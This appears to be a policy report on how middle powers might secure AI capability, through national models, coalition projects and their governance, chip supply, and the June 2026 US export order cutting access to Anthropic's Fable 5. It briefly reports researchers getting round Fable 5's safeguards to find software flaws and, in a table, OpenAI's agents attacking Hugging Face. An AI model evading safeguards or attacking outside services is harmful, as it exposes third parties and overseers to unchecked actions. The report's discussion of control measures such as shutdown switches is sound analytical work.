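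Woodward and Rogoyski describe Lumen Sovereign as an open-weight model. Cosine promises customers a copy on their own machines, but its announcement doesn't mention publishing the weights. If the company keeps them private, British users could depend on Cosine for the next version, though a British court could enforce their contracts. Cosine aimed to have the model ready by the end of 2026. In October techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government* still described it as under development.

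It is very unlikely to be a frontier model in the sense used here, given the machine it runs on, although Cosine calls it one. It could still be good at the work Cosine has in mind, such as testing a bank's cyber defences or investigating suspicious payments, where secure operation and specialised data may matter more than matching the newest Claude or GPT.

Britain is buying computers for researchers, stakes in promising companies and some models for sensitive work. Its AI Security Institute gives ministers an independent view of what foreign models can do. None of this secures access to the leading American models. The government had signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, but British users lost access to Anthropic's best models in June, along with everyone else.

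If this judgement is wrong, it will most likely be because of the unit's investment in Ineffable. Silver wants AI to learn from its own experience instead of from human text, and a better method could make up for a shortage of chips. But if it worked, richer companies would quickly copy it or try to buy the firm. The government could block a sale under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but it couldn't stop researchers from leaving.

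The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* proposes a national laboratory for open-source AI instead of a British frontier model. The laboratory would cost far less and would add to the supply of open models that most countries' fallback plans rely on. It would still need more computing power than Britain now offers its start-ups.

### Mistral and the South Korean contest

France's clear national champion is Mistral, which was founded in Paris in 2023 and sells its own models to companies and governments. French public bodies are among its investors and customers. It also has to satisfy private investors and lenders, so it has a stronger reason than a state laboratory to make something people will pay for.

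Mistral is now building its own data centres. Seven non-American banks lent it $830 million for a site near Paris with 13,800 Blackwell chips and 44 megawatts of power, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A site of that size would cost $1.5–1.7 billion at Bernstein's prices, so the loan would cover about half. Mistral wants 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027, which would cost $7–8 billion at the same prices and give it about a twenty-fifth of the power in Leicht's plan.

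Mistral's models are also well below the scale of the leading ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses outside estimates to place both Mistral and Canada's Cohere below California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Mistral has had more success supplying other governments. Its open models tie with Google's Gemma as the second most common starting point for the national models that CNAS tracks.

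In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five company-led teams to build AI models from scratch with public help, and it planned to eliminate the weakest in stages until two remained. In January 2026 it dropped two teams, including one led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, whose model had reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen.

CNAS gives unusually full details of another entry, A.X K1, from a group led by SK Telecom. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for each token. The developers trained it on about 10 trillion tokens in 73 days, using between 1,024 and 1,536 H200 chips that SK Telecom had bought itself. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token, so the total was roughly:

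6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴

This is a fiftieth of the Californian threshold and less than DeepSeek used for V3 a year earlier. SK Telecom published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model.

Holding a contest instead of backing a single champion lets the ministry compare the teams on the same tests before it commits more money, and no company can take the ministry's support for granted. But it also divides scarce chips. By the lag formula, putting five equal teams' chips into one model would gain about seven months. The rule against borrowed components also gave up some progress. Nobody could have switched off the part that Naver copied, so the independence gained by the rule matters more for prestige and skills than for supply.

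The French approach is probably better for ensuring that a model still works after a cut-off, because Mistral already has customers who run its models on their own machines. The Korean approach is better for finding out whether a country has a team worth backing. Neither approach would reach the frontier without far more chips than either country has now.

### What an attainable portfolio costs

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states without frontier developers buy more modest capabilities. Their figures are only rough orders of magnitude and come from a draft that has not yet been peer-reviewed. The right-hand column shows their ranges for a hypothetical mid-sized country over four years.

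| Element | Woodward and Rogoyski's range | Example over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic machines to run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | $150 million |
| Legal and technical control of data | Modest | $10 million |
| Models adapted to national languages and needs | Less than $10 million each | $60 million, for three models redone every year |
| Evaluation and talent | Tens of millions of dollars a year | $160 million |
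| Total | | $380 million |

The total is about 1/1,300 of Leicht's budget. A country much poorer than Britain could afford a smaller version, and several such countries could share the machines.

If two-thirds of the $150 million for the first item went on hardware, it would pay for only 13 Vera Rubin racks at $7.5 million each. That is enough to run 13 copies of Kimi K3, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips per copy and each rack has 72. Thirteen copies could serve many civil servants who ask occasional questions, but far fewer if each had several agents working all day. Electricity would add about $20 million over the four years.

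Woodward and Rogoyski want critical organisations to use at least two outside suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and to rehearse switching to the domestic fallback, since having the machines isn't enough if nobody has practised using them. They also want governments to take the low-cost step of negotiating exemptions for allies and advance warning of any restrictions.

### The case against settling for it

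The portfolio leaves a country weakest where its opponents have the best AI. Woodward and Rogoyski think a trailing model can handle much routine defensive work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, but accept that it provides only a minimum level of protection.

The fallback also depends on foreign developers continuing to publish their models. In July 2026, when the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, 179 founders and companies wrote to it defending the models. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement supporting open models. OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying on the opposing side.

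Spending on evaluation usually gives a government little control over foreign models. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without frontier developers and found that almost none of their testing bodies has the power to act on its results. Outside the European Union, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A government can refuse to buy a model that fails its tests, but it usually can't make a foreign company fix it.

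A country that only adapts other developers' models also loses skills, because its people don't learn how to train a large one and the best of them may leave for places where they can. The South Korean figures suggest that a country like Britain or Japan could improve the portfolio by training a new model from scratch every year or two, which would keep a team that knows how to build one. At $3 a chip-hour, the final run of A.X K1 would have cost $5–8 million, about as much as Woodward and Rogoyski allow for adapting a model. Salaries, data and failed experiments would multiply that several times, but such a country could still afford it.

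The economic objection, that a country with older models falls behind in productivity, is harder to answer. But building alone would not close that gap for any of the seven countries, since their own models would also trail the frontier. The portfolio is the better choice for a country acting alone as long as it can also buy frontier access in normal times. If these countries permanently lost that access, they could build comparable models only by pooling their money, chips and researchers.

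## International bodies and coalitions

Countries that cannot afford a frontier AI programme alone could build one together. Proposals for such joint programmes differ most over the role of the United States. Some need it as the main partner, because it controls the supply of chips and hosts the companies with the know-how, while others are meant to free their members from its control.

| Design | Members | Money | Votes | Owner of the model | Location of the chips |
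|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory, like CERN | Mostly European states | National contributions | One per country | The laboratory, which publishes its results | One main site, or members' public supercomputers |
| Jointly owned operator, like Intelsat | The United States and eight allies; others can buy in | Shares | In proportion to shares | The organisation | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
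| Coalition company | The EU, Canada and Australia; others later | Mainly national treasuries | Left to the founders | A company that the members own | Spread across the members |
| US-led partnership, like the F-35 | The United States, its allies and large companies | Governments and investors | The United States leads | Open; on the F-35 pattern, the leading country and its contractors | One main cluster |

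CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, exists because accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries. Belfield sees the same pattern in AI computing, but thinks CERN is a poor template for frontier AI, which has far more military value than particle physics. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. An AI laboratory with the same rules would make each new model available to its members' rivals.

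Forethought proposes building AGI under the same arrangement as Intelsat, which owned the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat's members bought shares, paid to use the system and earned a return, while private companies did the engineering. The founders of the AGI project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and they would hire one or more existing developers to build the models. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

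There are two proposals for a coalition company. Abecassis and colleagues propose a few core sites, with members contributing money, chips, data or staff in return for access. Leicht proposes a company run by leading researchers. Each government would appoint a "project czar", a senior official who would explain the project to the government and warn the researchers when they are about to cross a political red line. Treasuries would bear the early risk and own the company, as European governments did with Airbus, and could sell part of it later.

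Belfield's model for an allied AI project is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with eight allies. A partner's contribution determined how much technology it received, which contracts its companies could bid for and when it got its aircraft. He thinks such a project would be harder to bring about than a private or national one.

### Who would decide to train, halt or release

Forethought's plan has the most detailed rules. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and later buyers up to 23 per cent. The last 10 per cent would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models. A simple majority of votes would decide everything except a list of major decisions. That list doesn't include starting or halting a training run, so the United States could decide either alone, within a safety policy that needs two-thirds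 of the votes.

The plan's main text and its draft treaty set different conditions for releasing a model. The main text requires two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders, while the draft treaty requires only the two-thirds vote. If only the founders had votes at the start, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, or 78 per cent, and under the draft treaty could release a model without anyone else's agreement.

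The founders' shutdown switches partly correct this imbalance. If each founder could use its switch alone, New Zealand could stop a training run that the other eight wanted. But half the chips would be in the United States, which could disconnect the switches there.

The original Intelsat gave its smaller members more say. Under its first agreements, the United States had about 60 per cent of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members. For budgets, contracts and launches, this fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions by two months but not block them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

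At CERN, member states approve the research programme and the budget by a two-thirds majority, and scientists choose the experiments. That works for plans made years ahead, but an AI laboratory that discovered a dangerous ability in its model would need someone with the power to stop work the same day.

In the company Leicht proposes, presumably the research leaders would make such decisions and the czars could object on behalf of their governments. He sets no rule for what happens when the czars disagree. Abecassis and colleagues would let the founding members decide whether to license a model, run it centrally or publish its weights.

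Belfield describes a technical way to share control, as part of a separate agreement on chips. The chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. In a joint project, this would give every member a veto over training, whereas Forethought's voting rules make training the easiest decision to approve. The signature requirement would not stop anyone from running or copying a finished model.

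### Half a million chips or three million

Abecassis and colleagues relied on three sources of computing power in Europe: JUPITER, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips; Alice Recoque, a French one due in 2026; and five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Together these would provide a little over half a million chips, about a sixth of the 3 million that Leicht thinks a project needs to match a leading American laboratory. By the lag formula, that shortage alone would put the partnership eight months behind.

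Abecassis and colleagues hope to make up the difference with better ideas. They point out that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for much less money, and that a public project wouldn't have to compete for market share. They also think that progress in reasoning may require new methods more than larger training runs. Their proposed partnership would run many small experiments and a few large projects, and would specialise in reliable systems for industries that can only use AI they trust.

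To cancel out a sixfold shortage of chips, the partnership's algorithms would have to be six times as efficient as the leader's. At a threefold improvement each year, they would have to be

ln 6 / ln 3 = 1.79 / 1.10 = 1.6 years

ahead. They would also have to stay ahead after the leader had read the papers or hired some of the staff. Leicht regards such bets as long shots, because a company with more chips is more likely to find a new method first. Even if the partnership found it, the company could soon apply it on six times as many chips.

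Abecassis et al. and Leicht both think that researchers from middle powers would return home for the right project. Abecassis et al. put more weight on an ethical mission and shared governance, along with substantial salaries. Leicht agrees that the mission matters, but thinks the best way to create one is to recruit respected research leaders first and let them persuade other researchers to join.

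Leicht is probably right about what it takes to reach the frontier by known methods. Half a million chips could produce a good model that trails the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues accept that keeping up would take much more investment, but they also value what a failed attempt would leave behind, such as trained staff, data and computers.

### The European Union's gigafactories

The half-million chips are also behind schedule. EuroHPC, through which the EU and its members buy supercomputers, says in *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) that the Alice Recoque supercomputer will now arrive in 2027. It only opened bidding for the gigafactories on 30 July 2026, and wants up to seven, three large and four medium. Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich* reports that each medium site must have at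 least three times the computing power of the JUPITER supercomputer.

Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November. By early November, Playtech's *Gigafabricile AI ale Europei* (2026) gave deadlines of 3 December for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium ones. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* then reported an extension to 30 December for the category in which a Spanish consortium is bidding. EuroHPC still plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and the sites should open within 18 months of that, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). That would be the second half of 2028. This may be optimistic for Poland, which wants a site. Rzeczpospolita cites an industry estimate that an average data centre there takes 49 months, including 25 months for permits and appeals.

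The funding is also uncertain. The European Commission hopes for €30 billion, up to €10 billion of it public, but Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, found only about €1 billion committed at the launch. The EU offers up to €1 billion for each large site and €500 million for each medium one, or up to €5 billion for three large and four medium sites. National governments must at least match the EU's contribution. Eighteen of the 27 have promised about €3 billion in total and the other nine have promised nothing, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which cites Politico. The Dutch government wrote in March that its budget had no room for the commitment.

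Most of the public money depends on the EU's budget for 2028–34, which governments and the European Parliament are still negotiating. In November, 59 European founders and scientists warned that any AI funding left out of that budget would not exist before 2035, as IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) reports.

At Bernstein's October prices, €30 billion would buy 0.8 to 0.9 gigawatts of data centres, about a sixth of Leicht's 5–6 gigawatts. A joint programme could use only part of this capacity, because private consortia will build and run the sites and public money can cover at most 35 per cent of the investment. The public money will buy computing time, which the Commission intends for companies, universities and public bodies. If governments secured a third of the capacity and gave it all to one programme, that programme would have about an eighteenth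 of Leicht's capacity. With algorithms six months old, it would be about 15 months behind a developer with the full 5–6 gigawatts.

### The European Future AI Initiative

A second European project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), looks more like CERN. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it on 2 December 2026. Its non-profit laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. A consortium of the member states will own the laboratory, which will choose its own projects and divide the computing time among them.

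EFAI's first phase should have just over €1 billion in resources, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million chip-hours a year, enough to run about 11,400 chips continuously. At DeepSeek's efficiency, those chips could do about 10²⁶ calculations a year, just enough for a single model to reach California's threshold if it used all of them.

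The founders want the laboratory to work on models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for science, rather than copy today's chatbots. In June, Leicht complained that EU institutions announce lofty ambitions and then underfund basic research that will pay off too late, and EFAI fits that description. Its €1 billion, spread over five years, is less than a five-hundredth of the annual spending in his budget. A small laboratory could still discover something important, but the founders want open science, so richer competitors could use the discovery too. The founders also want to create start-ups, and they haven't yet said under what licence the laboratory will publish its models.

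Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said on 30 November that Europe "may be behind in building the frontier models", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. Her envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, counted 59 advanced models from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe, including Britain. He wants to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5 per cent to 15 per cent by 2030, but mainly recommends using AI in industry, according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*.

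### The record of earlier joint projects

| Project | Cost | Schedule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's Large Hadron Collider | Roughly a fifth over budget | Due in 2005, started in 2008 | Member states, with one vote each |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | About €5 billion planned, over €20 billion now | Due in 2016, now 2034 | Seven members, unanimously on the main questions |
| Airbus A380 | About $11 billion planned, perhaps $25 billion spent | Nearly two years late | One company by then; earlier, French and German partners with equal shares |
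| Galileo | About €3 billion planned, some €10 billion by 2020 | Due in 2008, first services in 2016 | EU governments and the European Parliament |
| Intelsat | $200 million raised by its American member | Global coverage five years after the agreement | Members, with votes weighted by use |
| F-35 | $233 billion planned, over $400 billion now | Due in 2010, in service in 2015 | The United States, after consulting partners |

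Belfield gives $400 billion as the F-35's initial research and development cost, but that is close to the cost of developing and buying the whole American fleet. The eight partner countries paid about a tenth of the development cost. Sharing the cost of a US-led AI project with allies might therefore save the United States less money than he suggests, and the allies would have little say in the project because they contributed little.

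Intelsat was founded unusually quickly. The US Congress passed the founding law in August 1962, and the first members signed an agreement two years later. Forethought attributes this speed to interim rules that postponed the hardest disputes and to the small number of negotiators, since the Europeans bargained as a bloc. The United States also already had the technology, and Europe had no realistic alternative. Members received contracts in proportion to their investment only if their companies competed on price and quality. In ITER, by contrast, each member supplies parts from its own industry, so a late part from one country can delay all the others.

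Intelsat started quickly under interim rules, which its members replaced in 1973 with rules that capped the American share of votes at 40 per cent. The United States accepted the cap because it cared most about the early decisions. It might refuse similar terms for AGI if it expected its dominance to grow.

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, is the closest precedent for building a second system because another country owns the first. The American armed forces run GPS, and until 2000 they deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate. The US government at first objected to Galileo because its signals would overlap with military GPS. In 2004 the EU agreed to change one of the signals so that American forces could jam Galileo in a war zone without also jamming military GPS. Private companies were supposed to pay for much of Galileo, but their consortium collapsed in 2007 and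 the EU paid instead. The AI gigafactories depend on private investors for an even larger sum.

The Galileo satellite navigation system was eight years late but still worth having, because the technology had changed little. A late AI cluster loses its value much faster. Suppose a coalition planned a cluster as large as the leader's and built it at the planned size, while the leader's computing power grew fivefold each year. A one-year delay would leave the coalition about seven months behind, with a fifth of the leader's chips. A three-year delay, like the Large Hadron Collider's, would leave it 21 months behind.

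### What could break a coalition

An American refusal to sell chips would do the most damage. Abecassis and colleagues assume that the chips will stay available. Leicht thinks a government that restricted frontier models would be unlikely to let an openly rival project buy the hardware to build its own. His main hope is that Nvidia, which wants more customers and has more influence in Washington than Anthropic, would lobby for the sales. The EU has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, as El Derecho reports, but these fall under a trade deal with the US, which gives Washington more leverage.

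Washington could also tempt members away one at a time, perhaps with data centres and exemptions from export controls. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join at all. To hold the others, he suggests that a member that leaves should lose its shares. This would deter a member only while its shares were worth more than the American offer. Suppose a member owned a tenth of a company that would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. At a 30 per cent chance of success, leaving would cost the member an expected $30 billion. If setbacks cut the chance to 5 per cent, leaving would cost $5 billion, which a modest American offer could beat. Leicht also proposes a stronger safeguard, under which members would hand over most of the money and other resources at the start, in a form they could not take back.

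Partners have left international projects and later returned. Britain withdrew from Airbus in 1969 and rejoined ten years later. The United States left ITER during its design phase in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003. Partners have also lost access to systems they helped to build. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and the EU excluded Britain from Galileo's secure military service after Brexit. A country that joins an AI coalition would therefore want its own copy of the model as well as a share in the company.

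Slow decisions can hurt a project before it starts. The members of ITER argued for about 18 months over whether to build it in France or Japan. An AI coalition could avoid choosing a single host by spreading its data centres across several countries, but Abecassis and colleagues note that chips still perform somewhat better when concentrated in one place. They want managers who can act without waiting for consensus among governments. Leicht would keep the czars out of technical work for the same reason.

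More members also mean more people who could leak secrets. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch contractor of the British, Dutch and German uranium company Urenco, took its centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to make nuclear weapons. Forethought proposes encrypting the model's weights and giving each founder part of the key, so that nobody could unlock them without two-thirds of the founders. This would protect a stored model, but the weights have to be unlocked inside the chips that run the model, so its security in use would depend on those chips and the people who maintain them.

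Voters may lose patience during the two years or more before the coalition produces its first frontier model. Leicht expects AI to become less popular as people lose jobs and criminals misuse it, and some voters will object to paying for technology that frightens them. He hopes they will direct most of their anger at American companies, since the coalition wouldn't need to sell addictive products or chase consumers. But the coalition would also have to justify the protected markets and years of subsidy that its models would need. Nine European governments have declined to commit even the relatively small sums a gigafactory requires.

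### Withholding lithography machines

Leicht proposes what he calls a coercion shield against a chip ban. If Washington stopped chip sales, the coalition would withhold extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and raw materials, as well as memory chips if South Korea or Japan had joined. The threat is aimed at Nvidia as much as at the government, because losing its own supplies would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby against the ban. The coalition would ask only that existing sales continue.

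ASML's largest customers include the memory makers in South Korea and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips that the coalition wants to buy. Cutting off TSMC from ASML's machines would reduce the coalition's own future chip supply along with Nvidia's. It would also turn Taiwan, and probably South Korea, against the project.

Washington also has the advantage of speed. An American ban would stop deliveries at once, while withholding new lithography machines would take years to reduce chip output. If the coalition also refused spare parts and maintenance, chipmakers would suffer much sooner. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its machines in Taiwan remotely. But that would cause a worldwide shortage of advanced chips, for phones and ordinary computers as well as for AI, so Washington might not believe the threat.

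The United States could also retaliate by withholding the American light source that ASML needs, or by threatening allies over trade and defence. Belfield doubts that East Asian countries could do without American protection, or that Britain and France could replace it. The Netherlands would bear much of the economic cost, and any coalition would need its consent.

The shield might still prevent a half-hearted ban. Leicht expects the Americans to believe they are far ahead, so they might tolerate a project they didn't take seriously. Forethought thinks that allies' threats need not be very credible if their demands are small. But Washington would have more reason to stop the project as it approached the frontier, so the shield would weaken just as the coalition neared success. Leicht calls the project a highly risky bet and admits that it would use up leverage that could otherwise get middle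 powers access to American models.

### Monopoly or inspection

The case for an international AGI project is strongest if nobody else is building AGI. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from this monopoly, combined with limits on any one country's power. A monopoly would let the project pause for long periods, develop useful applications before dangerous ones, and keep its models secure more easily. A coalition that had competitors would be just as slow to make decisions but would have no time to spare.

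To create the monopoly, members would agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ calculations outside the project without its permission. Other countries that kept to the limit would get shares, cheap access and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI. The project would also make its training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise have been. By the lag formula, that alone would put it five to ten months ahead of a developer with equally good algorithms. A ten-month lead is just enough for a six-month pause if the coalition takes four months to decide when to resume.

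Intelsat held a near-monopoly for more than a decade. The Soviet Union set up a rival only in 1971, and it stayed small, partly because most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic. China has much more reason to compete in AI, and already does. Unless China joined or accepted the limit, Forethought's project would have a monopoly only among American allies. Forethought also warns that a single project would concentrate power and could slow innovation. Members would gain little independence from the United States, which would control training.

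A coalition of middle powers would not have a monopoly on advanced AI. It could protect its members' access to AI, but it would add another competitor to the race, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams usually increase the risk of disaster. Forethought lists threatening to race ahead with fewer precautions as one way allies could push the United States into a joint project.

A joint laboratory could also distract governments from inspections and treaty limits. Few officials understand frontier AI well enough to negotiate about it, and years spent negotiating the laboratory's site and each country's share would leave them less time to work on rules for everyone. A government with its own frontier project may become less willing to accept limits on such projects. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own all dangerous nuclear activities. The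 Soviet Union refused, and the plan failed. CERN, a joint physics laboratory, opened in the 1950s but did not limit any country's weapons. Governments later settled for a less ambitious system, with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency from the late 1950s and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

Belfield proposes combining an inspection agency, an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that accept its rules, and a joint project. Abecassis and colleagues add that countries with their own frontier model would have more influence over any treaty. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither establishes which measure should come first. A monopoly would depend on inspections, since members would need to know that nobody was secretly training above the limit. Inspectors could start with the existing companies and data centres, without waiting for governments to agree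 on who should own a joint model.

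## How responsiveness, reliability and accountability trade off

A firm can stop a training run in an afternoon, while a coalition may need months to agree on the same step. The firm responds faster to events, but the coalition's members can vote for a change of course, whereas the firm's customers can only ask for one. A fair comparison needs measures that show who benefits:

| Property | Measure | Example |
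|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness to events | Days from a warning to action | OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Responsiveness to citizens or member states | Time from a clear demand to a changed policy | Intelsat's members waited nine years for rules that capped the American share of votes |
| Reliability for the owner | Outages, missed deliveries and safety failures | The EU's Galileo began service eight years late |
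| Reliability for foreign users | Days of lost access, and days of notice | Foreign customers lost Anthropic's two best models for over two weeks, with no notice |
| Accountability | Who can demand reasons, overrule a decision or dismiss those who made it | Anthropic's co-founders hold a majority of the votes, so other shareholders can't outvote them |

A programme that responds well to events can still respond badly to citizens. For example, a developer might repair a flooded data centre within days but spend years fighting neighbours who never wanted it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an American survey in which opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in four months.

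The measures also have to count false alarms, because a programme that stopped at every warning would have an excellent response time but nobody could rely on it.

### The export order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong ones and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive cyber work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to get round Fable's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names their report as the trigger for what followed:

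- *12 June.* At 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees. Commerce set a deadline of 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.
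- *16 June.* Bloomberg published the letter, which Commerce had kept secret.
- *23 June.* Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.
- *26 June.* Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored that model for a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed off.
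- *30 June.* Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models.
- *1 July.* Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide.

The June letter was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. Just Security, an online law journal, notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the June letter was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

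Commerce relied on a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground obviously justifies an order that covers every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also points out that Commerce issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user never sees the model's weights or code, so it is very hard to argue that Anthropic "released" the technology to that user.

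Commerce published no criteria for how dangerous a model had to be. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. China, by contrast, published its rules for releasing models in 2023, as Compliance Week observes. This makes Beijing's rules easier to predict in this respect, but Chinese voters cannot remove the people who write them.

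Allied governments lost access along with everyone else. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* relays reports that the cut-off extended to the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Britain asked for an exemption and didn't get one.

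G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that several delegations proposed a "trusted partners" scheme to Lutnick, which would give allied countries or companies access to the best American models. President Macron said he expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis. The angriest reactions came from politicians outside the negotiations. The Edge Singapore quotes Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, as saying Washington saw Europe "as an enemy, not as a friend and ally".

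In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues against calling the order a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He thinks it probably arose from a security concern, whether or not the response was proportionate. Americans lost the models too, which supports his view. However, a company whose software has stopped working is harmed even if the order was aimed at someone else. Motive matters mainly for predicting the next order, and without published criteria a foreign government has little other evidence to use.

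### What the order gained and cost

The order was a success if measured by the time from warning to action. Commerce acted within 24 hours of a company's complaint, according to the think tank CEPA, and no legislature or international body could have acted that fast.

It is less clear what the speed achieved. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the flaw could have made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor vulnerabilities. It later found that several weaker models could identify the same ones, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, which the US government could not order withdrawn. In the one case where Fable had written code to exploit a vulnerability, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including one of its own small models, Haiku 4.5.

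Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But according to Anthropic, Commerce's own testing centre, CAISI, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the company is right, stopping Fable 5 prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have switched to another model the same evening.

The order led Anthropic to make one technical change: it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic could have done this work with the model online, or with only cyber-related requests blocked. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government had no such intermediate remedies ready and no standard process for choosing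 between them.

The restriction took a day to impose and 18 days to lift. In Fortune (2026), a Commerce spokesman defended the two weeks up to the first exemptions as diligent work. Two weeks is quick for a negotiation about export law but a very long interruption for an online service. Cloud companies often promise 99.9 per cent availability, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. Fable 5's 18-day interruption was about fifty times that limit.

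The practical damage was smaller than this suggests. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The same order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would have done far more harm.

The loss of reliability also affected some users more than others. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites officials and executives who said the Pentagon and other American agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models while the public had no access. When Mythos 5 came back, American organisations got it first. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which reprints an Axios report, says the European Commission was still hoping for access to Mythos in early July and was using an OpenAI cyber model in the meantime.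 The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

Accountability for the order was thin, though not entirely absent:

- *Demanding reasons.* Anthropic could ask in private. Its customers and allied governments depended on a leaked letter and on statements from people such as Sacks, who no longer held his White House post.
- *Overruling.* A court could in principle set the order aside. But the export control law exempts Commerce's decisions from most ordinary judicial review, which leaves challengers mainly with the argument that Commerce exceeded its powers or broke the constitution. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit began.
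- *Dismissing.* Lutnick signed the letter, so at least everyone knew whose decision it was. The president can dismiss him and American voters can replace the president, but foreign users can do neither.

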